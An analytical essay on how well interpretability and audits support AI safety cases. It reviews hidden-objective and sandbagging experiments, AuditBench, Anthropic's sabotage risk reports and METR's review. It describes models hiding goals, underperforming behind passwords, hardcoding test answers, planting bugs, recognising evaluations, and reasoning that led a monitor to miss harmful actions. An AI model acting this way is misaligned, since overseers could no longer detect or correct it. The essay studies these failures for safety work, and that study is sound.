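Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. Jerry Fodor argued in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that beliefs are inner states that have content and cause behaviour. On his view, Mythos 5 believed its target was simulated only if something inside it represented that claim and helped cause its actions in the right way. Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has beliefs, however it works inside, if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs. A sceptic could accept the predictions and still regard the beliefs as a useful fiction, as when people say that water seeks its own level.

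Mythos 5 is a hard case on any of these views. It said that the internet was simulated, but it was twice as likely to admit that it might be causing real harm when told that its answer was private. Stronger evidence changed its statements but not its actions. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that people can be in between believing something and not believing it when they have only some of the dispositions that go with the belief. Perhaps there is also no yes-or-no answer to whether Mythos 5 believed the internet was simulated. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

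A safety case can often avoid the question by reporting the dispositions separately. For anyone thinking of using Mythos 5, the most important fact is that moderately strong evidence of real harm did not stop it, and this is true whatever it believed. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the incident when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning. The reasoning had led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The monitor would have been more useful without the reasoning, and we can say so without a theory of belief.

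The dispute matters more for the claim that a model has no hidden harmful goal. If goals are distinct inner states, as Fodor's view suggests, researchers could in principle find one by searching the activations, and a thorough search that found nothing would be good evidence that there was none. But Dennett described a chess program that, according to a rival program's designer, thought it should get its queen out early. This description was useful and predicted the program's moves accurately, although nothing in the program represented such a rule. The tendency to move the queen early resulted from many other parts working together.

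A model could have a harmful goal without representing it anywhere. An AI agent might reliably gather more access than its work requires because of many small habits, none of which represents access as something to pursue. A search for a representation of the goal would then find nothing, however good the tools were. So a developer needs some reason to think that a harmful goal in this model would have its own representation before treating an empty search as evidence that the model has no such goal.

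## Testing the method on models with a known flaw

A developer who can't say what a harmful goal would look like inside a model can still try to measure how often a search would find one. Usually, researchers implant flaws in models, called model organisms, and give them to auditors without saying what the flaws are. The share of flaws the auditors find estimates *d*, the chance of detection, and the share of healthy models they wrongly flag estimates *f*, the chance of a false alarm. These two rates determine how strongly a search that finds nothing supports the claim that a model has no harmful goal.

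Most published audits combine interpretability with other methods, such as talking to the model or reading its training data. A successful audit may therefore be weak evidence that interpretability works.

### A hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to seek high scores from reward models, the automated scorers that developers use in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of this training. The model first read documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. It then learned to act on 47 of these biases while hiding that it was doing so.

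Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine its internals and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and it failed. Because the successful teams had both kinds of access and the fourth had neither, the comparison doesn't show how much examining the internals helped. The invented study was in the training data, so a team could find the objective by searching for the right words.

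Later work suggests that the sparse autoencoder's training data mattered a great deal. Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented study. The autoencoder may have been mainly a way to search for documents that revealed the flaw. If a goal arose by accident, there might be no such documents to find.

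### Reading the objective from activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same flawed model to test natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions. They trained the autoencoders only on general text, without the invented study. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if its report established that the model knew its odd habits exploited known biases of reward models. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the descriptions but no access to the training data. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

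This is good evidence that reading a model's internals can add information, since the auditor had no documents to search. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions of the model's activations that identified this as a known reward model bias. Training had taught the model to hide its motive in conversation but evidently had not removed the motive from its activations.

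Earlier research on the same model helped the researchers choose where to look. It had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the model, so they read activations from there. Descriptions from autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the model covered some of its habits but never mentioned reward models. Somebody auditing an unfamiliar model would have to guess the layer or train autoencoders at several.

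A detection rate of 15% is also low. Even with no false alarms, one search that found nothing would raise the odds that a model is healthy by less than a fifth. Twenty separate searches would find this objective at least once more than 90% of the time, but they would also produce many wrong reports, and somebody would have to recognise the right one. The win rates don't measure how often the auditor would report a flaw in a healthy model.

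### Fifty-six flawed models

One flawed model can't show how a method's success varies from flaw to flaw. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 flawed models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They used 14 hidden behaviours, including flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. They implanted each behaviour in some models with documents describing it and in others with conversations demonstrating it, and used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing.

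An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It has a second AI model write many opening passages for the model under investigation to continue, and the continuations often reveal what that model's training documents were about.

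The five tools that use internals included two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle. Whether they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating discreet answers | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Imitating discreet answers | Almost none |
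| Documents | Also penalised for confessions | Down 3.5 percentage points |
| Demonstrations | Also penalised for confessions | Down 3.8 percentage points |

Extra tools can distract the auditor. Steering the models towards honesty led them to report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these. Its success rate with this tool fell to 22.3%. The agent also failed to follow up good leads. One model faked solutions to impossible problems by writing code that listed the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

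These rates therefore measure a tool and an auditor together, and a more capable auditor might do better with the same tools. They also overstate success, because an auditor who makes ten guesses and gets one right has not reached a conclusion. A developer deciding whether to release a model would still have to rule out the nine wrong guesses.

### A contest over hidden abilities

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors can catch models that hide their abilities. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, did badly on tests unless the input contained a secret password, which let the red team prove that the ability was there. Oak's password was indenting the description of its tools by two spaces instead of four. The other three models did not hide their abilities, though two had odd behaviours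 meant to mislead the auditors.

In the first phase, a blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running deception probes, and judged only one model correctly. It rightly suspected Oak, but it also suspected all three healthy models and said it was confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a smaller model's answers, so its mistakes looked like genuine errors. Yew, one of the healthy models, was a copy of a small model that the blue team already trusted, padded with layers that did nothing. The blue team gave Yew a 95% chance of sandbagging, partly because it expected a larger model to do better.

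The probes gave better evidence than the blue team's conclusions suggest. Their scores were high across many tests on Cedar, and more consistently high there than on any other model. But the team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, with some reason, because a healthy model's habit of using double negatives also raised their scores. On Oak, the team told the model to do badly on purpose, saw that the probe's score didn't rise, and rightly disregarded that probe.

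In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores so much that the team changed its mind about Cedar. The team still judged only two of the five models correctly, because it ran out of time to try training on the hacking tasks where Oak was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues tried this after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Healthy models sometimes improved too, by ten points in one case, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding its ability.

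This may not matter for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A developer can train the model on a correct answer and then measure its ability, without deciding whether it held back on the earlier test. This was the most useful method in the contest, and it needed no access to activations. But training on examples of one task did not reveal Oak's ability at another, so developers would need a correct demonstration of each task that worries them.

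### Anthropic's tests of its own audits

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 and its later risk update for Mythos Preview describe four exercises besides the hidden-objective audit:

| Flawed models | How Anthropic searched | What this tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with instructions to behave oddly in one of ten ways | Automated audit, with no human help | Behavioural auditing | Found 7 of 10 |
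| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 that became misaligned in realistic training | Automated audit and a brief manual review | Behavioural auditing | Rated all four worse than comparison models |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to undermine Anthropic, but not to hide it | A person working with an auditing agent | Human and automated auditing, with no stated role for internals | Found all three and accused neither of two healthy models |
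| A model that plants bugs only after repeated use with the same memory file | Anthropic's alignment audit | The audit as a whole, with no stated role for internals | Missed |

None of these exercises shows how often interpretability finds a hidden goal. The hidden-objective audit comes closest, but its successful investigators could also search the training data.

Anthropic says that its audits detected the misaligned models in every exercise before the one with the memory file. That is true only if one counts exercises rather than behaviours, because the audits missed three of the ten behaviours in the first exercise in the table. One of the three, a reluctance to do good research, looked like ordinary weakness. It is among the behaviours that most concern Anthropic in its own use of the models.

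The result for the four versions of Sonnet 4 is also weaker than it looks. The manual review found highly concerning deception in all of them, but it also found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in all four comparison models. The audit could still rank the flawed models below the others. But a developer auditing a new model has no version without the flaw to compare it with, so the developer would need to know what score is bad enough to count as a detection.

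The model with the memory file wrote good code until several sessions had shared the same file. Anthropic had not trained it to keep quiet about this flaw in other situations. The audit never created those conditions, so it missed the flaw. If a flaw appears in one situation in 10,000, an audit of 2,000 randomly chosen situations has about an 18% chance of encountering it. Reading activations may not help, since the relevant state may arise only when the trigger is present. Anthropic thinks its interpretability work would probably have caught a misaligned goal active in many contexts, but not a flaw that was inactive in the contexts it studied.

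Anthropic's monitoring caught the bugs, and its staff do not currently use its models in a way that would trigger them. But a new tool with a shared memory could quickly change that.

### How much a few trials can show

Suppose an audit finds four flaws in four trials. The true detection rate could be 100%, but it could also be much lower. To find a 95% lower bound, we look for the rate at which four successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

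*d*⁴ = 0.05, so *d* ≈ 0.47

Finding the flaw in four out of four models is compatible with an audit that misses about half of all flaws. Finding it in seven out of ten gives a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 93% for the true success rate. A true rate below 35% would make seven or more successes very unlikely, and a true rate above 93% would make seven or fewer very unlikely.

Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden harmful goal, and that false alarms are negligible. After a search that finds nothing, the suspicion falls to about 6.7% if the detection rate is 35%, the low end of that interval, and to about 0.8% if it is 93%, the high end. The first result would hardly change anyone's decision about releasing the model, but the second might.

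False alarms also need to be measured. A method that flags neither of two healthy models could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The three healthy models in the sandbagging contest show that this is a practical concern.

To show with 95% confidence that a search finds at least 90% of flaws, a developer would need 29 successes without a miss. To show with the same confidence that it finds at least 99%, the developer would need 299. These numbers assume that the trials are independent, but many trials are not. The four versions of Sonnet 4 came from one study and became misaligned in similar ways, so a search that finds one is more likely to find the others. Sheshadri and colleagues ran almost 900 investigations with each set of tools, but their models have only 14 different behaviours between them. Repeating an audit on the same model gives a better estimate for that model, but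 doesn't show how the audit would do on a new kind of flaw.

An average detection rate can also hide important differences between flaws. Using only conversation, the agent in *AuditBench* recognised excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. A developer worried about a secret loyalty needs the detection rate for secret loyalties. Combining the results of Anthropic's exercises into a single rate would be a mistake, because they used different auditors, models and flaws.

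### Do implanted flaws resemble natural ones?

All these bounds assume that the test models resemble the real danger, and more trials won't help if they don't.

Implanted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues, citing Minder and colleagues, point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of its activations. A tool might detect these traces of recent training, but a goal that developed gradually over the whole of training might leave none as distinct. The models in most of these exercises are also weaker than the ones developers now need to audit. A more capable model might work out that it was being audited and adapt, which a model that simply hides an ability behind a password can't do. For this reason, Taylor and colleagues warn that training may be less reliable at revealing abilities that a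 model hides to serve a goal.

But implanted flaws can also be harder to find. Cedar learned directly when to fail and how to do so convincingly. A model that decided to hide an ability might first have to work out which questions to get wrong, and auditors could notice this in its written reasoning or activations. Cedar and Oak may not represent themselves as hiding anything, so a deception probe may have less to detect. In an earlier practice game, the blue team did better against models trained on the answers of a model told to underperform, which sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes.

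Tools that put activations into words face a related problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model may be unable to describe the trigger of an implanted backdoor, even though mechanistic methods can detect it. They don't know how often this happens. A natural goal that shapes much of a model's thinking might be easier to describe.

Anthropic adds that hidden misalignment has been difficult to create on purpose. Models it trained to lie usually admitted it when pressed, and the model with the hidden objective needed a lot of extra training before it stopped revealing it. This suggests that small mistakes in training are unlikely to produce a well-hidden goal, at least in the models Anthropic studied. The evidence is weaker for more capable models, which may need less training to hide a goal.

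Tests on model organisms probably overstate how well some tools detect flaws and understate how well others do. A method that compares a model before and after training will look better than it is, because the change that implants the flaw is small and recent. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may look worse than it is, because implanted flaws often need no reasoning. A detection rate for a whole audit combines these errors in unknown proportions. Developers should report a rate for each tool, and shouldn't describe a rate measured on model organisms as either a best or a worst case.

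### Better test models

A developer can depend less on any one way of implanting flaws by using several and reporting the worst result. Sheshadri and colleagues found that success rates averaged over all their tools were 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Someone who tested only the easiest type would have been too optimistic about auditing in general and would also have concluded that internal tools help.

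Models that have distracting habits but no flaw are also useful. They let testers measure false alarms, and they prevent auditors from succeeding just by noticing that a model has recently been trained. Auditors shouldn't know how many models are flawed, and the people who build the models should try to defeat the tools being tested. In the sandbagging contest, the red team wasn't allowed to train its models directly against probes or other internal methods, so the results don't show how well those methods would work against a model trained to evade them.

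The most realistic option is to let the flaw arise by itself. The four versions of Sonnet 4 became misaligned in variants of Anthropic's ordinary training, and nobody specified what they should do wrong. But Anthropic describes the result as a general tendency to misbehave that varied between settings, rather than a consistent hidden goal. The Haiku model had a definite hidden objective, but only because researchers put it there. So far, none of the exercises has used a model that both developed a coherent goal by itself and hid it well.

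Developers could also check whether their audits had found the flaws that turn up in real use. Anthropic reports that the most concerning behaviour of early versions of Mythos Preview appeared when its own staff used the model for complex work, not in its evaluations. The evaluations missed this flaw, and it was clearly realistic because it arose in real use. A list of such cases would still be biased, because it would leave out flaws that nobody noticed, such as a well-hidden goal.

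## Checking published safety cases claim by claim

Anthropic has published a series of reports arguing that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on goals of their own. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), judged the risk from that summer's models to be very low but not fully negligible. These reports have the parts of a safety case: a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. They also cite work on the models' internals. For each passage that cites such work, we can ask which kind of understanding the claim needs and which kind the evidence provides.

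### The argument about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 assesses the risk of sabotage, which it defines roughly as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic concludes that the risk is very low but not negligible.

Most of the argument concerns *coherent misaligned goals*, which a model would pursue across many situations and try to hide. In *context-dependent misalignment*, the model takes on a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations, and does nothing elsewhere to advance or hide it. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have coherent misaligned goals, but accepts that there may be rare context-dependent misalignment it hasn't found and relies on safeguards to contain it.

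The argument against coherent misaligned goals has three claims:

- *Claim 1.* Models trained by Anthropic's current methods are relatively unlikely to have such goals.
- *Claim 2.* Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6.
- *Claim 3.* Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from that assessment.

A fourth claim, that the model has limited ability to reason covertly and carry out long plans, supports the argument that the safeguards are adequate. Anthropic considers none of the first three sufficient by itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader document from the same month, uses the same headings for its claims about sabotage.

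Claim 2 says that a search found nothing, and Claim 3 is about how likely the search was to find something. In the notation used earlier, Claim 3 is a claim about *d*, the chance of detection. Four passages in the report use evidence from internals:

| What Anthropic claims | Evidence from internals | What the claim needs | Gap | Does Anthropic admit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent models such as Opus 4.5 had no coherent misaligned goals | A limited amount of investigation | A measured detection rate, or translation and a nearly complete explanation | Kind | Partly: it calls the work limited |
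| The assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Interpretability investigations, alongside behavioural tests | An accurate record of the search | None, as worded | Not applicable |
| Evaluation awareness did not stop the tests from revealing important problems | Most of the tests that matter to the argument, run with and without steering | Causal intervention on a state that demonstrably tracks recognition of tests | Nobody has shown that steering reliably removes recognition | Partly: it calls evaluation awareness its biggest challenge |
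| Investigators would probably have caught a goal active in many contexts | Several person-weeks of open-ended work | A measured detection rate | Kind | Partly: it says "likely, though not certain" |

Claim 2 has no gap because it only reports the result of a search. "We found no evidence of a hidden goal" is true if the searchers looked and found nothing, however badly they looked. A gap appears only if someone reads it as "there is no hidden goal", and Anthropic needs Claim 3 to reach that conclusion.

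### Several person-weeks of looking

The report uses interpretability most directly in a short section supporting Claim 3. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks investigating Opus 4.6 without a fixed plan, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated agents. Anthropic thinks they would probably have caught a coherent misaligned goal that was active in a broad variety of contexts, but doesn't think they would have caught misalignment that was inactive in the contexts they studied. It also says that its research can't yet give a comprehensive account of a model's goals and reasoning.

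These are fair admissions, but "likely" is an estimate of *d* that nobody has measured. If it means between 70% and 90%, and false alarms are negligible, then finding nothing cuts the odds of a broadly active goal by 70% to 90%. That would make this short section one of the strongest parts of the argument. If the true figure were 15%, about the success rate of an automated auditor reading activations in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiment, the odds would fall by only 15%. Experts with weeks to spend should do better than one run of an automated auditor, but we don't know how much better, and Anthropic doesn't give a figure.

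The estimate also assumes that a goal would have its own representation for the investigators to find, but a harmful tendency made up of many small habits might not have one.

### Would the conclusion stand without internals?

I would expect most readers to reach the same conclusion if Anthropic deleted every passage about internals.

Anthropic says that most of the argument depends on what it expected before training, its alignment findings, its safeguards, and the limits of the model's capabilities. Interpretability is only one contributor to the alignment findings. Anthropic also describes eight pathways by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe and lists the factors that make each one unlikely, and none of these factors is a finding about the model's internals. It says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive assessment by studying a model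 in isolation. It compares this to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out deception in a person, and concludes that it must look for converging evidence from several sources.

Converging evidence is much weaker if all the sources could be wrong for the same reason. The other support for Claim 3 is mostly behavioural. Opus 4.6 gets dates wrong, ignores tools it has and deletes files by accident, so it seems too unreliable to hide something through many tests. When researchers told it to complete a hidden side task in SHADE-Arena while a monitor read its reasoning, it succeeded only 18% of the time. Replacing its written reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase didn't make its answers worse, which suggests that the text contains no hidden code.

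A model with a hidden goal might fail the SHADE-Arena tasks on purpose. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, for the reasons it gives under Claim 1, but those include the lack of warning signs from earlier models, which is reassuring only if those models couldn't hide their goals. Claim 1 also relies on how Anthropic trains its models, and the earlier models were less capable, so the argument isn't entirely circular. Still, a sufficiently deceptive model could undermine several pieces of evidence at once.

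Evidence from internals is less exposed to this problem, because a model can fail a test on purpose more easily than it can control its activations. Interpretability therefore matters more to this argument than its small role suggests. It would help most with the pathway in which a model repeatedly does slightly poor work on safety research. The only strong factor Anthropic lists against that pathway is that the model has no propensity to do this, so the argument there depends heavily on a claim about the model's inclinations.

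### What METR accepted and what it doubted

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers two versions of the report, the one Anthropic published on 11 February and a revised one from 3 March. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and answered more than two dozen questions. In both editions of the review, METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It also agreed with Claim 2 but was "Uncertain" about Claim 3.

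These verdicts are consistent, since one can accept that a search found nothing and still doubt that it would have found much. METR thought the evidence for Claim 3, taken together, wasn't convincing. Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. It expected models to recognise the invented scenarios as artificial, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Those misses are evidence about *d*. They are a reason not to assume that the assessment would catch a coherent goal, though they don't show that it would miss one, since a coherent goal might leave more traces.

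METR also complained that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as a sign of coherent misaligned goals. Without a threshold, Anthropic can explain each bad result as an isolated fault. Anthropic gives this type of explanation when it attributes most of the misbehaviour it found to the simple goal of completing assigned tasks. The explanation is plausible, but would be more convincing if Anthropic had said in advance what would refute it.

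The reviewers could doubt Claim 3 and still accept the conclusion because they had other evidence. They wrote that they were more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it decided to release the model. A developer can use such evidence to justify keeping a model in service or taking the next step of a gradual release, but not the first step.

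Anthropic's revision improved one of METR's verdicts. METR "mostly" agreed with Claim 1 when it reviewed the February text, and agreed without that qualifier in March. It had objected that the argument dealt mainly with reinforcement learning, although misalignment could also arise when a model first learns from large amounts of text or when it imitates examples. METR's verdict on Claim 3 did not change. Rewriting probably can't do much for that claim, and METR recommended investigating more deeply both evaluation awareness and reasoning that conceals misbehaviour.

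### Steering in the Mythos Preview update

In April 2026, Anthropic published its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. It rated the risk as very low but higher than for previous models. Interpretability no longer has its own section, and its main role is to help address the concern about evaluation awareness.

The more important of Anthropic's two kinds of evidence is monitored use of the model by its own staff, which involves no test for the model to recognise. Ordinary work contains few extreme or hostile situations, so Anthropic covers those with automated audits. It then uses steering to check whether the model behaved well in the audits only because it recognised them. Steering therefore matters most for extreme or hostile situations, where real use provides the least evidence.

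The experiments modestly increased cooperation with misuse and had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Anthropic describes three weaknesses in this evidence. It has no direct evidence that steering would reliably reveal misbehaviour that depends on the model thinking a situation is real. Nobody has shown that Hua and colleagues' success with the method carries over to Anthropic's audits. Anthropic also didn't apply steering in its most realistic audits, which gave the model real tools on isolated computers.

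The last of these gaps is one of scope, and rerunning the realistic audits with steering would close it. More steering wouldn't close the others. Even if Anthropic inhibited the same directions in every scenario it could think of, the results wouldn't show that the model had stopped recognising tests. Showing that would require either connecting the directions to test recognition, which is a translation, or measuring how often steering exposes misbehaviour in models known to misbehave.

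The question matters in practice because the model often seems to recognise tests without mentioning them. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that readings of Mythos Preview's internals suggested unspoken suspicion of a test in about 29% of transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests. But all the models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked to, and AISI concluded that the good results were not enough to show that models would never undermine safety work. An outside test with the same weakness as the developer's own tests adds little reassurance about that weakness.

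### Ruling out unknown propensities

Anthropic reaches its conclusion about Mythos Preview by elimination among three possibilities: the model has no unknown propensities that would increase the risk, it has some and hid them, or it has some that the assessment never triggered.

Anthropic cites tests of the model's ability to keep secrets as evidence against hiding. Mythos Preview completed the hidden task undetected in about 3.8% of SHADE-Arena runs with long written reasoning, up from roughly zero for earlier models. In another test, researchers gave it a password to protect, and an AI investigator could often get it to reveal the password over a long conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that both tests put the secret in the prompt, and that such a secret may be harder to keep than a goal acquired in training. It cites the variety of real work its staff gave the model as evidence against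 propensities that the assessment never triggered. It concludes "with moderate confidence" that there are no unknown propensities of the relevant kind.

Neither step depends on the model's internals, so the conclusion would hold without the steering experiments, though readers would have less reason to trust the audits of extreme situations. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, has challenged the claim that the assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment. It doesn't regard current assessments as critical, because models at this level of capability seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If that is right, the low rating may be correct even though the assessment does little to justify it. But that argument won't apply to much more capable models.

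Anthropic gave less weight to Mythos Preview's apparent good intentions than it had given to Opus 4.6's two months earlier. It lowered its rating of lack of propensity from strong to moderate as a factor against both poor work on safety research and the poisoning of future models' training data. This seems reasonable, because failing to find a hidden goal is weaker evidence when a more capable model might be better at hiding one.

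### Unknown misalignment in the August report

Anthropic's next full risk report, from August 2026, covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which is slightly more capable overall. The report defines a computation as misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it (quoted by the blogger thezvi, 2026, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic suggests that such understanding might come from "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist".

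This definition is good because it counts a model that schemes silently as misaligned even when its answers look harmless. It also means that claims about how often misalignment occurs are claims about the model's internals. Showing directly that a model has no misaligned computations requires a cross-level translation, and Anthropic concedes in the definition that the tools for it may not exist. Behavioural evidence can support the claim only indirectly, through an argument that misaligned computations would eventually affect what the model does.

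Anthropic divides the risk into three parts and treats each as a product:

risk = Σ (probability that the misalignment exists) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of the harm not prevented)

It then argues for a rating of most of the terms. "Pervasive" misalignment occurs across a broad range of inputs.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
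| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

The claim about known misalignment depends little on interpretability, because Anthropic has seen the behaviour and can judge the harm. The claim about unknown pervasive misalignment depends almost entirely on the first term, detection. thezvi objects even to the modest rating for prevention, arguing that pervasive misalignment could be unknown only if detection had already failed. The objection is persuasive because the two terms are not independent. The models most likely to have escaped notice are also the ones whose harm Anthropic is least likely to prevent.

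Anthropic supports the "very low" probability with four arguments. First, earlier models had similar training and showed no such misalignment. Second, researchers have found it hard to produce misalignment that is both pervasive and subtle, though Anthropic became less confident of this after Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, was hacked in an incident that began with failures at OpenAI. Third, misalignment is unlikely to appear in use if it didn't show up in training. Fourth, the alignment assessment offers many opportunities to notice misalignment. Interpretability contributes at most to the fourth argument, so the evidence is different in kind from a claim about computations.

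All of this depends on another claim, that the models lack strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that if this is false, many of its other claims fail too. thezvi points out that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with covert capabilities might recognise, but finds some reassurance in results from natural language autoencoders. Examining internals helps here because it could reveal recognition that the model doesn't state. It provides only limited evidence, though, since in an earlier blackmail test the same method found awareness of being tested less often than the model stated it outright.

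thezvi also asks whether Anthropic would really notice if something went wrong. Its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and Anthropic discovered the resulting break-ins only when it reviewed past runs after the events at OpenAI. This doesn't show that the models can hide anything, but it does weaken the inference from "nobody noticed" to "nothing happened".

### From "very low" to "low"

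Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Taken at face value, Anthropic's claims still implied that the risks they covered were very low, but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of the argument.

A small loss of confidence in a claim can greatly increase the estimated risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if the models lack covert capabilities and 1 in 100 if they have them. Someone who is 99% sure that the models lack them should put the overall risk at about 2 in 10,000. Someone who is 90% sure still believes the claim, but should put the risk at about 11 in 10,000, more than five times as high. These numbers are invented, but the same effect can make the final rating less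 favourable than the individual claims suggest. It is also why independent evidence for the claim about covert capabilities would be so valuable.

In its September assessment of incidents involving its own models, Anthropic found that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. Those incidents therefore don't refute the claim about covert capabilities, but they do show that a model can do serious harm openly while attempting an assigned exercise. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK AI Security Institute's incident when it published the August report.

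Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, had the authority to request an external review of that report but had not, according to thezvi. An outside reviewer with access to unpublished evidence could have examined the claim about covert capabilities the way METR examined Claim 3.

### A case that makes no claim about goals

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* took a different approach. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argued that a model can cause severe harm by scheming only if it can evade oversight and reason well about its own situation. They wrote five tests of the first ability and eleven of the second, and none of the models they tested showed a concerning level of either. Their safety case and an external review of it in April 2026 both rest on behavioural tests.

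This is an inability argument, so it doesn't depend on a model's goals. The claim would hold even for a model with a terrible goal, as long as the model couldn't act on it without getting caught. The claim is also easy to refute, because a model passing the tests would be a clear warning, whereas there is no agreed test for a hidden goal.

But a model might fail the tests on purpose. To recognise the tests and hide its ability, it would need the very skills they are supposed to measure, so failure alone can't show that it lacks them. As with any claim that a model can't do something, developers also need a method, such as fine-tuning, that is known to draw out hidden abilities.

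The argument also stops working as models improve. AISI found that every model it tested could tell the test scenarios from real use, which suggests that developers can no longer count on models having poor situational awareness. They could still argue that a model is bad at acting covertly, and Anthropic makes much the same argument in its reports. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had already stopped relying on most other limits to the model's abilities. The two companies' cases are therefore more similar than they look, but Google DeepMind avoids making a claim about goals that current interpretability can't support.

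### Rewriting one claim

Anthropic has corrected one overextended claim in the Mythos Preview update. It originally wrote in the introduction that it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. It later revised this to say only that there is an achievable path to significant improvement, at least for the alignment failures already identified in this model. The revised claim no longer covers failures that nobody has found.

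The update's conclusion about evaluation awareness needs similar treatment. In the summary of its alignment evidence, Anthropic says that evaluation awareness doesn't significantly undermine its findings, because much of the assessment drew on the model's actual work for Anthropic's staff and because steering "did not show an increase in risk-relevant behavior".

The second reason overstates the evidence given earlier in the same document. Steering did increase cooperation with misuse, so the sentence is true only if "risk-relevant" excludes that behaviour. The effects on deception and power-seeking were "limited", not absent. The summary also leaves out Anthropic's admission that it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably detect the misalignment in question. Someone who read only the summary would think that Anthropic had looked for this misalignment with a proven method and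 found none.

A version that matches the evidence might read:

In monitored use inside Anthropic, Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless steps to complete a task and very rarely hid them, but it showed no sign of a hidden goal. This is the main reason to think that evaluation awareness has not distorted the findings, though it is stronger evidence about ordinary work than about extreme or hostile situations. Inhibiting directions associated with recognising tests modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. This result adds little support, because nobody has shown that the method would reveal misbehaviour that appears only when the model thinks a situation is real.

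This version puts the stronger evidence first and says where it applies. It describes the effects of steering without using the term "risk-relevant", so readers can decide which behaviours matter. Anthropic could still be moderately confident in its overall conclusion, because it never depended much on steering.

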